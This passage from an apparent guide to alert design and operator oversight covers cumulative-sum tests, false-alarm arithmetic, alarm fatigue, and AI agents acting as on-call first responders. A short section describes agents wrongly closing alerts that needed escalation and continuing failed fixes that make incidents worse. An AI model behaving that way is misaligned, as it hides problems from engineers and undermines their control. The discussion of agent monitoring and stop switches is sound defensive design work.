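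The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by keeping a running score. The department first chooses the change it wants to catch, such as a rise in the error rate from 2% to 7% because of a scratched lens. Each checked image then changes the score according to how much better the higher rate explains the result:

error: add ln(0.07 / 0.02) = 1.253

correct judgement: subtract ln(0.98 / 0.93) = 0.052

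The score never falls below zero, and the alert sounds when it reaches 4. Errors are rare when the error rate is 2%, so each one is strong evidence that the rate has risen and counts for much more than a correct judgement.

Here is how the score might rise after the lens is scratched:

| Result | Images checked so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 correct, then an error | 12 | 2.0 |
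| 5 correct, then an error | 18 | 3.0 |
| 8 correct, then an error | 27 | 3.8 |
| 7 correct, then an error | 35 | 4.7 (alert) |

Without the floor at zero, a good record would delay the alert. At an error rate of 2%, the score would fall by an average of 0.026 per image, reaching about −26 after 1,000 images. If the error rate then rose to 7%, the score would rise by an average of 0.039 per image and would need about 770 images to climb from −26 to 4.

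With the floor, the usual approximations for a limit of *h* are:

images needed to notice the change ≈ (*h* + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0390

images between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − *h* − 1) / 0.0263

| Limit | Images needed to notice a rise to 7% | Images between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 610 |
| 4 | 77 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 103 | 5,400 |
| 6 | 128 | 15,000 |

Each one-point increase in the limit delays the warning by about 25 more images and cuts false alarms to roughly a third. The increase is worthwhile if a late warning does little harm, but not if the drone might pass a dangerous bridge in the meantime.

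These approximations ignore overshoot. Each error adds 1.253 to the score at once, so when the score reaches the limit it usually goes past it, as in the example, where it jumped to 4.7. For a limit of 4, a fuller calculation gives about 89 images to notice the change (four or five working days at 20 images a day) and about 3,000 images between false alarms (about 150 working days).

The test depends on knowing the normal error rate. The department measured 2% on 266 images, but the true rate could be just over 4%. At 4%, the score would have no average trend, but chance variation would take it to the limit after roughly 250 images, giving the inspectors a false alert every two or three weeks. The test is also slow to detect a real rise from 2% to 4%, because the department designed it to detect a larger one.

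It also assumes that errors are independent, but errors on the same bridge are not, so the daily sample should come from as many bridges as possible.

### Why most alerts are false

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a system has a real problem in one hour of every 1,000. Its alert sounds in 95% of the hours with a problem and in 2% of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours, this happens:

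| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No problem | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, or about one in 22. Catching every problem would raise that only to one in 21, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to nearly one in three.

When this alert is silent, the chance of a problem is only about one in 20,000, so an operator can reasonably get on with other work. When it sounds, the chance rises from a baseline of one in 1,000 to one in 22. Probably nothing is wrong even then, but the risk is high enough to justify a quick look, though rarely an evacuation.

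A team can raise the share of its alerts that are real by requiring a second sign of trouble. If a second detector were just as good and made its mistakes independently, about 69% of the alerts on which both agreed would be real, and both would still detect 90% of problems. But detectors often make mistakes for the same reason, as when fog obscures the view of two cameras at once.

### How people respond to unreliable alerts

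An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) compared earlier experiments and estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability, counting both correct alerts and correct silences. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies and a more formal method. Their estimate was 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%, so the evidence supports only a rough threshold.

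This rule is not much use for rare problems. The alert in the table above is right in 98% of hours, far above the crossover, but 21 of the 22 times it goes off are false alarms. Almost all its correct responses are silences in hours when nothing happened. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It comfortably passed the 65% mark when they counted all its correct silences and failed when they counted none. They suggested counting a silence only if it gives the controller useful information, which seems right.

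#### False alarms and misses

False alarms and misses also have different effects. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007), 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and pressed a key when a gauge left its permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to judge. The gauge failed in half of the 30-second trials.

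One group had no aid. The others had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |
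| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long as students with no aid and were worse at telling real failures from normal readings. They agreed with 93% of the real alerts, so they weren't simply ignoring them. They apparently checked the gauge first, but still accepted about a third of the false alerts.

The students' joystick control was worse with this aid than with the perfect one, even before any alert sounded. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they reduce people's trust in the aid as a whole, including their trust that silence means no failure.

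The groups had only eight students each, and other work suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used alerts about nearby aircraft, and alerts that were prone to misses harmed performance. Those results favoured accepting some extra false alarms. A designer can't settle the question from these experiments alone, because the answer depends on how much harm a miss would do and how easily the operator can check an alert.

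#### Air traffic controllers

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore real alerts, or respond to them late, after many false ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in records of 495 alerts warning that aircraft were on course to pass too close together. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they neglected real ones or responded to them more slowly.

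In the student experiment, 32 of the 72 alerts (44%) were false, almost the same share as in air traffic control. The two groups probably differed because the students had to do arithmetic to check an alert, while the controllers could see the aircraft on radar and had often changed a course before the alert sounded. An alert is mostly a backup for experts who have a clear view of the situation.

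False alerts can still do harm, and some places have many of them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. A controller there who ignored every alert would almost always have been right, but would also have ignored the two that were not judged false.

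#### Hospital staff

Hospitals have many more alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms from patient monitors at three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average.

Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after a median of 132 seconds. Response time rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour when the alarm was low-severity, and for every 128 when it was high-severity. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to serious alarms by letting the others wait, which is sensible as long as the monitors grade severity correctly.

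Most alarms in intensive care need no response. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% are actionable, meaning that someone should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites research finding that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

Alarm fatigue means that operators respond more slowly and less often after many alarms that need no action. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites several studies in which more than 60% of alarms got no timely response. If most alarms need no action, many of those lapses may not have mattered, but some certainly did. The same paper reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June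 2012, 80 of them fatal.

Experience may not protect staff from alarm fatigue. In a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital (*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*), those who worked more than eight days a month reported about as much alarm fatigue as those who worked fewer. But a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

### How many alerts one person can handle

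Chemical plants and refineries have limits on alarms per operator. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre brings them together for plants with a central control room:

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
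| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The average allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. A flood begins when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The EEMUA figures here come from the guide's third edition, which has since been replaced by the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

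The target of one alarm every ten minutes equals 144 a day, but real plants have often had far more. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, or one every 43 seconds. The target is achievable, since about a third of the 37 refining and petrochemical consoles surveyed in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) met it in normal operation.

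The peak alarm rate matters more than the average, because alarms are most useful when something has gone wrong, which is also when one fault sets off many of them. The Energy Institute reports peaks of 350 alarms in ten minutes in power generation. No one can read an alarm every two seconds, so the operator has to look for the cause some other way.

A limit on total alerts also shows how much of that limit each new tripwire would use. The alert in the earlier example sounds about 21 times in 1,000 hours, so one operator could have nearly 290 like it before reaching one alert every ten minutes. But that operator would be dealing with false alarms almost all day. The limits are for plants where an alarm is supposed to require action, and an engineer who supervises AI agents while writing code would probably want a much lower limit.

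### Making alerts easier to live with

#### Alerts that state how likely a problem is

A graded alert distinguishes a faint suspicion from a near certainty. The cumulative sum test makes this easy because the department can set two limits. The software might add a line to the inspector's daily summary when the sum reaches 4, and phone the inspector when it reaches 6. By the approximations above, there would be one false call in about 15,000 images, but the call would come 51 images later than the first notice.

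The Swedish figures suggest that people respond differently to different grades of alert, but in the cockpit experiment three grades were no better than two. Each grade should correspond to a different action. If the operator would do the same thing at amber and at red, one of them is unnecessary.

#### Alerts that wait for a good moment

McDermott and colleagues want a system to judge when it can interrupt its operator. A pilot on final approach doesn't need to hear about a fault in the cabin lights. This can conflict with their other requirement, that alerts come early enough to act on. An alert can safely wait only while the operator would still have time to respond before harm occurs. The operator has weeks to deal with the worn motor, so that alert can wait until the drone has landed, but an alert that the drone is drifting towards a pier can't wait at all.

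#### Limits that operators set

Operators know which alerts waste their time, and they can adjust a limit to the case at hand. A nurse might lower the heart-rate limit for an athlete whose pulse is always slow. But an operator who is tired of an alarm may be tempted to loosen its limit too far. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that hospitals have widened heart-rate limits to reduce alarms, which makes the alarms less sensitive, without follow-up data on safety.

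Process plants use a helpful compromise called shelving, which lets the operator silence a nuisance alarm for a set time before it comes back. Engineers can also use the record of shelved alarms to see which limits to reconsider.

#### Systems that pause themselves

A system can also stop when it crosses a limit, without waiting for anyone to read the alert. Pan and colleagues recommend that an AI agent's monitoring respond more strongly to more severe risks, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action, and isolating the system.

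Pausing works well where stopping is quick and safe. If a false alarm delays a coding agent by ten minutes, the agent in the example would lose about three and a half hours in every 1,000, which is worth it to prevent a deleted database. Pausing works badly for a system that can't stop safely. A drone can land, but if an autopilot switches itself off in a storm, the pilot has to take over a harder job with no preparation.

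### Agents that decide when to page a person

Engineers at software companies take turns being on call to respond to alerts at night. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, August 2026) proposed giving this job to AI agents. An agent would respond to every alert first, close the false ones with an explanation, and fix what it could. It would page a person, with the evidence already assembled, only for problems it could not figure out.

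Tane, who is building a company on the idea, argues that teams set alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is expensive. If an agent can read alerts at almost no cost, a team should want many more of them, including alerts for signals too weak to wake anyone for.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose an agent screens the 2,093 alerts from the earlier table, passing on 95% of the real ones and closing 95% of the false ones. A person would get about 190 alerts instead of 2,093, and nearly half would be real, but the number of missed problems would double from 5 to 10. The team could then lower the alert's limit so that it caught 99% of problems but gave false alarms in 10% of normal hours. The agent would have to read about 10,000 alerts, but the person would get only about 590, and the team would miss 6 problems, compared with the original 5.

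Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude became the first responder for failures in the system that tests and releases the company's code. A typical rule would page an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise log a note. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents under development for similar work.

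Anthropic sells the product it describes, and it doesn't report how often Claude closed an alert that it should have escalated. It acknowledges that Claude's first diagnosis is sometimes wrong.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but worries about the ones they can't handle. Tane expects the agent to page a person at that point, but Hochstein expects it to keep trying and make things worse. By the time people join, they have to understand both the original fault, which was already too complicated for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may also have to counteract fixes that agents are still applying.

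This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of such an incident, but the reasoning is strong. It resembles Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and little practice. Tane's plan requires an agent to recognise when it can't handle a problem, and the Princeton tests found that even the best agents were not very good at telling their failures from their successes. The problems an agent wrongly closes are also likely to be unfamiliar ones, so the 5% it misses may be worse than average.

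A team can get much of the benefit of an agent with less of the risk if the agent isn't the only thing that can page a person. For example, a fixed rule could page someone whenever customers have been unable to log in for ten minutes, or as soon as the agent's first fix fails. That person would also need a record of the agent's actions and a switch to stop it. Anthropic's setup kit for other companies starts with a read-only agent, which can give bad advice but can't make the fault worse by itself.

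Tane suggests trying an agent on the team's noisiest alert for two weeks and counting how often the engineers reach a different conclusion from the agent. This is a good start but a weak test. If the alert sounds ten times a day and one in 22 is real, two weeks will include about six real problems, and an agent that dismissed everything would agree with the engineers 96% of the time. Replaying past incidents to the agent, including a few strange ones, would test it better.

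### One alert, fully specified

Here is a complete specification for the alert on the bridge drone, with invented details where the earlier examples don't supply them:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Watched quantity | Wrong judgements in 20 dry-weather images a day, chosen at random from as many bridges as possible and checked by an inspector who can't see the drone's answer |
| Normal level | 2%, measured on 266 images with the current software |
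| Limit | A cumulative sum of 4, designed to catch a rise to 7% |
| Expected performance | Notices the rise in four or five working days on average, with a false alarm about every 150 working days |
| Time left to act | The department issues bridge reports ten working days after a flight, which usually leaves about a week to correct them |
| Recipient | The inspector on duty, then the head of inspections if nobody responds within one working day |
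| Message | "The drone got 5 of the last 35 checked dry images wrong. Normally it gets about 1 wrong. Open the five images." |
| Action | Check every dry image by hand, photograph the test wall to examine the lens, and recheck images taken since the score was last at zero |
| Afterwards | Record whether the alert was real, fix the cause, and restart the score at zero |
| Review | Every six months, and after every update to the drone |

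The last time the score was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the trouble began, so the inspectors don't have to recheck the whole year's images.

Some signs of a badly set alert are easy to see in the records. The IChemE Safety Centre lists chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, usually because the limit is too close to the normal level or the software reacts to every brief fluctuation. A short delay often fixes this. The Centre also lists stale alarms, which stay on for a day or more because nobody can or will act on them. It recommends looking at the ten most frequent alarms first, because a few bad ones often cause much of the load.

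Recipients' experience with an alert can also show that it needs changing. If they regularly dismiss it without opening the images, it is either too sensitive or too hard to check. If they hear about problems from customers or colleagues before the alert sounds, it is too slow or tracks the wrong quantity.

An alert that never sounds can be faulty too. Even if the drone were working perfectly, its alert should give a false alarm about every 150 working days, so the chance of two years of silence is only about 4%. The department should suspect that the results are no longer reaching the software, and can check by entering five made-up errors in a row.

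## Showing reliability to operators and checking that they can predict the system

Between alerts, operators judge a system's reliability from their experience and what its display shows. Experience can mislead them, especially when a system has behaved the same way for a long time.

### How people respond to changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in a flight simulation on a PC. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The computer's detection rate stayed the same for some people and alternated every ten minutes between low and high for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the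 alternating one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 people in more detail. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The constant system caught 14 in every block for half of its group and nine in every block for the other half. The variable system alternated between 14 and nine. Both systems therefore missed an average of 4.5 per block, which the participants had to catch. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of these, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The effect was large, since the published test statistics imply that it accounted for at least 18% of the relevant variance (partial eta squared) in every block after the first.

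In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting anything. People who were used to a constant system improved, but still did worse than the others.

Whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference. This suggests that constant reliability made people complacent more than high reliability did. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which the level of reliability did matter. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

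When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whether or not the system's reliability varied. The risk of missing a failure is therefore greatest when a busy operator uses a system with constant reliability, which describes a lot of expert work. Designers should not make a system less reliable to keep operators alert, but a long record without failures is a good reason to test whether operators would still notice one.

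People also find it hard to separate a system's performance from their own. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, participants steered a robot through difficult scenarios in which its reliability dropped at different points. The drops changed how much people trusted the robot, when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy, and how they rated their own performance. But their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. The timing of a drop also seems to matter, and a rating taken only at the end of a run can hide the effect of an early drop.

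### Ways of showing reliability

#### Figures for each circumstance

The simplest display is a short table of reliability by circumstance. McDermott and colleagues want systems to distinguish situations where the operator can rely on them, those that need more oversight, and those where their performance is unacceptable. For the bridge drone, these might be dry concrete, wet concrete and steel, respectively.

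Reliability figures for different conditions have to measure the same thing. One example in the MITRE guide is a targeting system that is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. These two numbers aren't comparable. If one image in 50 over water contains a target and the system never raises a false alarm, missing 22% of targets makes it wrong on only 0.44% of images, so it would be more than 99% accurate over water too. A commander needs to know the share of targets missed over land and the share missed over water.

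A table like this helps an operator decide where to look, but not which wet image the drone has misjudged.

#### Live confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that updates a decision aid's confidence from case to case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its current confidence. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes this as a trend display showing the current confidence and its recent history.

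Pilots who saw the live confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for any reliability display because the participants were experts doing a realistic version of their own job, and the results cover their actions as well as their judgments.

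Live information can also do harm when it is wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots had either no icing aid, an aid that showed the aircraft's status, or an aid that told them what to do. Both aids helped when their information was accurate, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, most of all when the aid gave commands. A status display leaves the pilot to choose the response, which gives more opportunity to notice that something is wrong.

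A live display is therefore only as useful as the confidence figure it shows. In the Princeton tests, the confidence of one recent agent barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Displaying that figure would give the operator almost nothing to act on.

#### Reasons for past errors

Explaining past errors helps operators recognise the conditions that cause them, but it can also make them trust the system too much, so the error rate should appear beside the explanation. McDermott and colleagues add that operators should learn about a system's weaknesses when they first start using it. For example, if a system has trouble picking out targets against blue-grey water, an operator who learns this only after the first missed target may already have stopped using the system over land too.

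#### A display of what comes next

Some fighter aircraft have an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots would hate it if the system took over without warning, and the MITRE guide describes how the head-up display warns them. Two chevrons (arrowhead shapes) appear, one on each side of the display, and move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will intervene. Their tips touch at the last moment when the manoeuvre can still work, and the system then pulls the aircraft up.

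The gap between the chevrons represents the time left. The pilot can see whether an early turn has widened the gap without reading a number or knowing how the software calculates the aircraft's path. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing and has a good view of a valley ahead still has time to act first.

The guide's simpler example is a green "armed" light on an autopilot panel, which shows that the aircraft will start to descend by itself when it meets the approach path. The Asiana pilots in San Francisco needed a similar, conspicuous sign that the autothrottle would no longer control their speed.

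The same idea can work for other systems that act at a known limit. If the bridge drone flies home at 20% charge, has 50% left and uses three percentage points a minute, the display can show that it will leave in ten minutes. An AI agent's actions are harder to predict because it may choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. But the software around the agent can show the next action that would be hard to undo, such as deleting a folder, and wait ten seconds before allowing it.

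#### Cues when the operator relies too much

People may not use a reliability display even when they can see it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) studied this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. Participants could hear the storm, see the screen darken and read a live indicator of the drone's reliability. They had already learned that people got about 75% of inspections right by hand.

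One group had no further help. For the others, the software gave a cue when someone chose the automatic inspection in the storm for at least the second time in three checkpoints. The cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
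|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Words | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behaviour, and the small rise could easily be due to chance. The written cue had by far the largest effect, probably because it referred to the choice people had just made. The group given the written cue was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (Cohen's *d* = 0.75, a fairly large effect). The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

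The accuracy figures can be explained by how often people inspected by hand. In the storm, hand inspections were right about 88% of the time and the drone was right 50% of the time. Someone who inspected 22% of checkpoints by hand and accepted the drone's result at the rest would be right on 0.22 × 88% + 0.78 × 50%, or 58%. At 63% by hand, the figure is 74%. Both are close to the observed accuracy. Even the best group was well below the 88% it could have reached by ignoring the drone, so the cue solved only part of the problem.

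The experiment has some weaknesses. It lasted less than nine minutes, the participants were members of the public, and the results exclude 78 of the 194 because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did benefit from a continuous display, perhaps because they had 28 approaches in which to learn what it meant. Okamura and Yamada accept that their participants might also have benefited with more time.

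To give a cue, the software also has to determine that the person would do better than the machine. The researchers knew this because they controlled the drone's reliability. In practice, the software would have to estimate it, and a wrong cue would discourage operators from using a system that was working. Cues do have the advantage of appearing only when someone seems to need them. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that continuous displays can add to the operator's workload.

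| Display | What it helps the operator predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for each circumstance | How often the system will be right in rain or in the dark | Doesn't identify the individual cases that will fail |
| Live confidence | Whether this case is doubtful | Does harm when the confidence is wrong |
| Reasons for past errors | The conditions that cause trouble | Can make a high error rate seem acceptable |
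| Countdown to the next action | When the system will act | Requires a known limit or a planned action |
| Cue about relying too much | That it is time to take over | Requires an estimate of who would do better |

A busy operator can't watch all five. A reasonable start is to show a table of figures and a countdown to any automatic action that would surprise people, and to add live confidence only if tests show that it separates good cases from bad ones.

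### What experienced users of AI agents do

Anthropic published a study in February 2026 of how people supervise its agents, including Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent work without needing approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

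CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces the main findings, reports that the time Claude worked before stopping in the longest sessions also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of it.

The figures suggest that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble, since complacency alone would presumably make them interrupt less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

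The difference between new and experienced users may have less flattering explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at that point and has less need to interrupt. People who give up on the agent never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been different from the start. Manual approval was also the default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether an engineer who stops the agent in 9% of turns is catching its mistakes or halting good work.

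In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several plans the agent would, by default, no longer ask a person to approve each step. One reason was that users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggested that approval had become a habit. The company reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though it has a commercial interest in longer sessions.

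A team can't tell from a 97% approval rate whether its engineers review requests carefully. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a careful engineer could approve nearly all of them. But an engineer who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate and would approve 97% of the dangerous ones. The team could test how carefully its engineers review by planting a few plainly wrong but harmless requests and counting how many they approve.

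### How well people foresee what language models get right

People tend to judge an AI model by the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people do this, across 79 kinds of task. After seeing a model get one question right or wrong, people changed their expectations of how it would do on another in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people too confident about the rest.

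A model's wording can also hide its low confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to different words. The two main experiments had 301 participants in total.

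The table shows discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | The model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers received very little of it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

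To remedy this, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. The researchers estimated this improvement by selecting from answers they had already collected, rather than testing a finished product.

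These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence. Most participants also lacked specialised knowledge. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Experts should do better than this, since a radiologist, for example, can check an explanation of a scan against the image. But an organisation can't assume that its own experts do better, and it can easily test them.

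### Why ratings of trust are not enough

The quickest way to check whether operators can predict a system is to ask them. The MITRE guide includes a form for this, covering eight of its ten themes. For predictability, the form explains that the system should communicate its intentions, goals and future actions, and gives the example of the green "armed" light. The operator then does the following:

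1. Rates the system's predictability as high, medium or low.
2. Describes what is already predictable about it.
3. Describes what needs to be more predictable.

Calibrated trust has its own rating and two similar questions. At the end, the operator picks the three capabilities that matter most for the system.

McDermott and colleagues tried the form on a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. They found that it worked better as an interview, because people's written answers became shorter and less useful as they went on. The open questions are the valuable part because the answers can give a developer a specific problem to fix, which a rating of "medium" does not. In the trial, one complaint was that tasks the system had started by itself appeared in a list without explanation, so users had to investigate why.

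The ratings are also weak evidence that operators can predict the system's behavior. An operator who wrongly believes that the drone works as well in rain as in sunshine may rate it as highly predictable, at least until something goes wrong. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states more generally that trust is calibrated only relative to what the system can do, so measuring calibration requires separate evidence of the system's performance.

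People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, report that Dzindolet and colleagues found that feedback about an aid's performance tended to raise people's stated trust, but their behaviour didn't match it. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend that designers concentrate on behaviour, such as which tasks people hand over and when they take back control. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people with more trust monitored less effectively, so high trust isn't reassuring in any case.

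### Testing operators' predictions

A direct test compares what operators expect with what the system does. It takes some preparation, but the system's records already contain most of the material needed.

#### Choose the cases

Testers should pick recent cases that the operators haven't seen, from each circumstance that affects reliability. A random sample may contain too few failures. The bridge drone makes errors on 2% of dry images, so a sample of twenty would contain no errors about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Testers can add more failures, but they should tell the operators. The test then measures only whether operators can pick out the doubtful cases, so testers have to ask separately what error rate operators expect in ordinary work.

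The mix of outcomes in the test scenarios also matters. One of the invented requirements for the route-planning tool was that planners correctly predict whether it will give a warning in at least 16 of 20 scenarios. If the tool gives a warning in 16 of them, a planner who always answers "warning" passes without knowing anything about the tool. With ten scenarios of each kind, that planner scores ten and fails, and someone who guesses at random has a 0.6% chance of passing.

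#### Ask before showing the result

For each case, the operator writes down what the system will do, how likely it is to be right, and whether they would check its work. The third answer matters most in practice. An operator who gives a 60% chance of success and still wouldn't check understands the system but isn't acting on that knowledge.

#### Score each circumstance separately

Suppose two inspectors each forecast the drone's success on 100 dry images and 100 wet ones. One answers 95% every time. The other answers 98% for dry images and 93% for wet ones, which are the true rates. Both inspectors' average forecasts are close to the drone's overall success rate of 95.5%, and their Brier scores are almost the same, at about 0.043 and 0.042. An evaluator has to compare forecasts with results separately for dry and wet images to see that the first inspector doesn't know that rain matters.

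Discrimination, or how well operators can tell the system's failures from its correct outputs, is also worth scoring. If the system's own confidence identifies failures better than the operators do, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the display should show that confidence. If the operators do better, their judgement should decide which cases get a second look.

Testers can also change the reliability partway through a test. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes experiments in which people classified ships with automated help. In one, the automation was right 90% of the time for some people and 60% for others during the first 40 decisions. Its accuracy then changed to 75% for everybody, without announcement. A team can use the same design with its own system and count how many cases pass before operators change their forecasts.

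#### Stage a first failure

Testers need to stage a failure in a simulator to learn what operators would notice on a busy shift, since forecasts made on a quiet afternoon don't show this. The failure should come without warning, after a long period of good performance. The operators should have other work to do at the same time, because complacency in the 1993 experiment disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Twenty minutes of normal running is a sensible minimum, since complacency took about that long to appear.

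Each operator can be surprised like this only once or twice, because afterwards they will be looking for the next failure. The sample size is therefore the number of operators, not the number of trials. If ten operators all notice the failure, up to 26% of similar operators might still miss it, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A small team can't show much from one round, but it can repeat the exercise each year with a different fault.

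#### Keep a log of surprises

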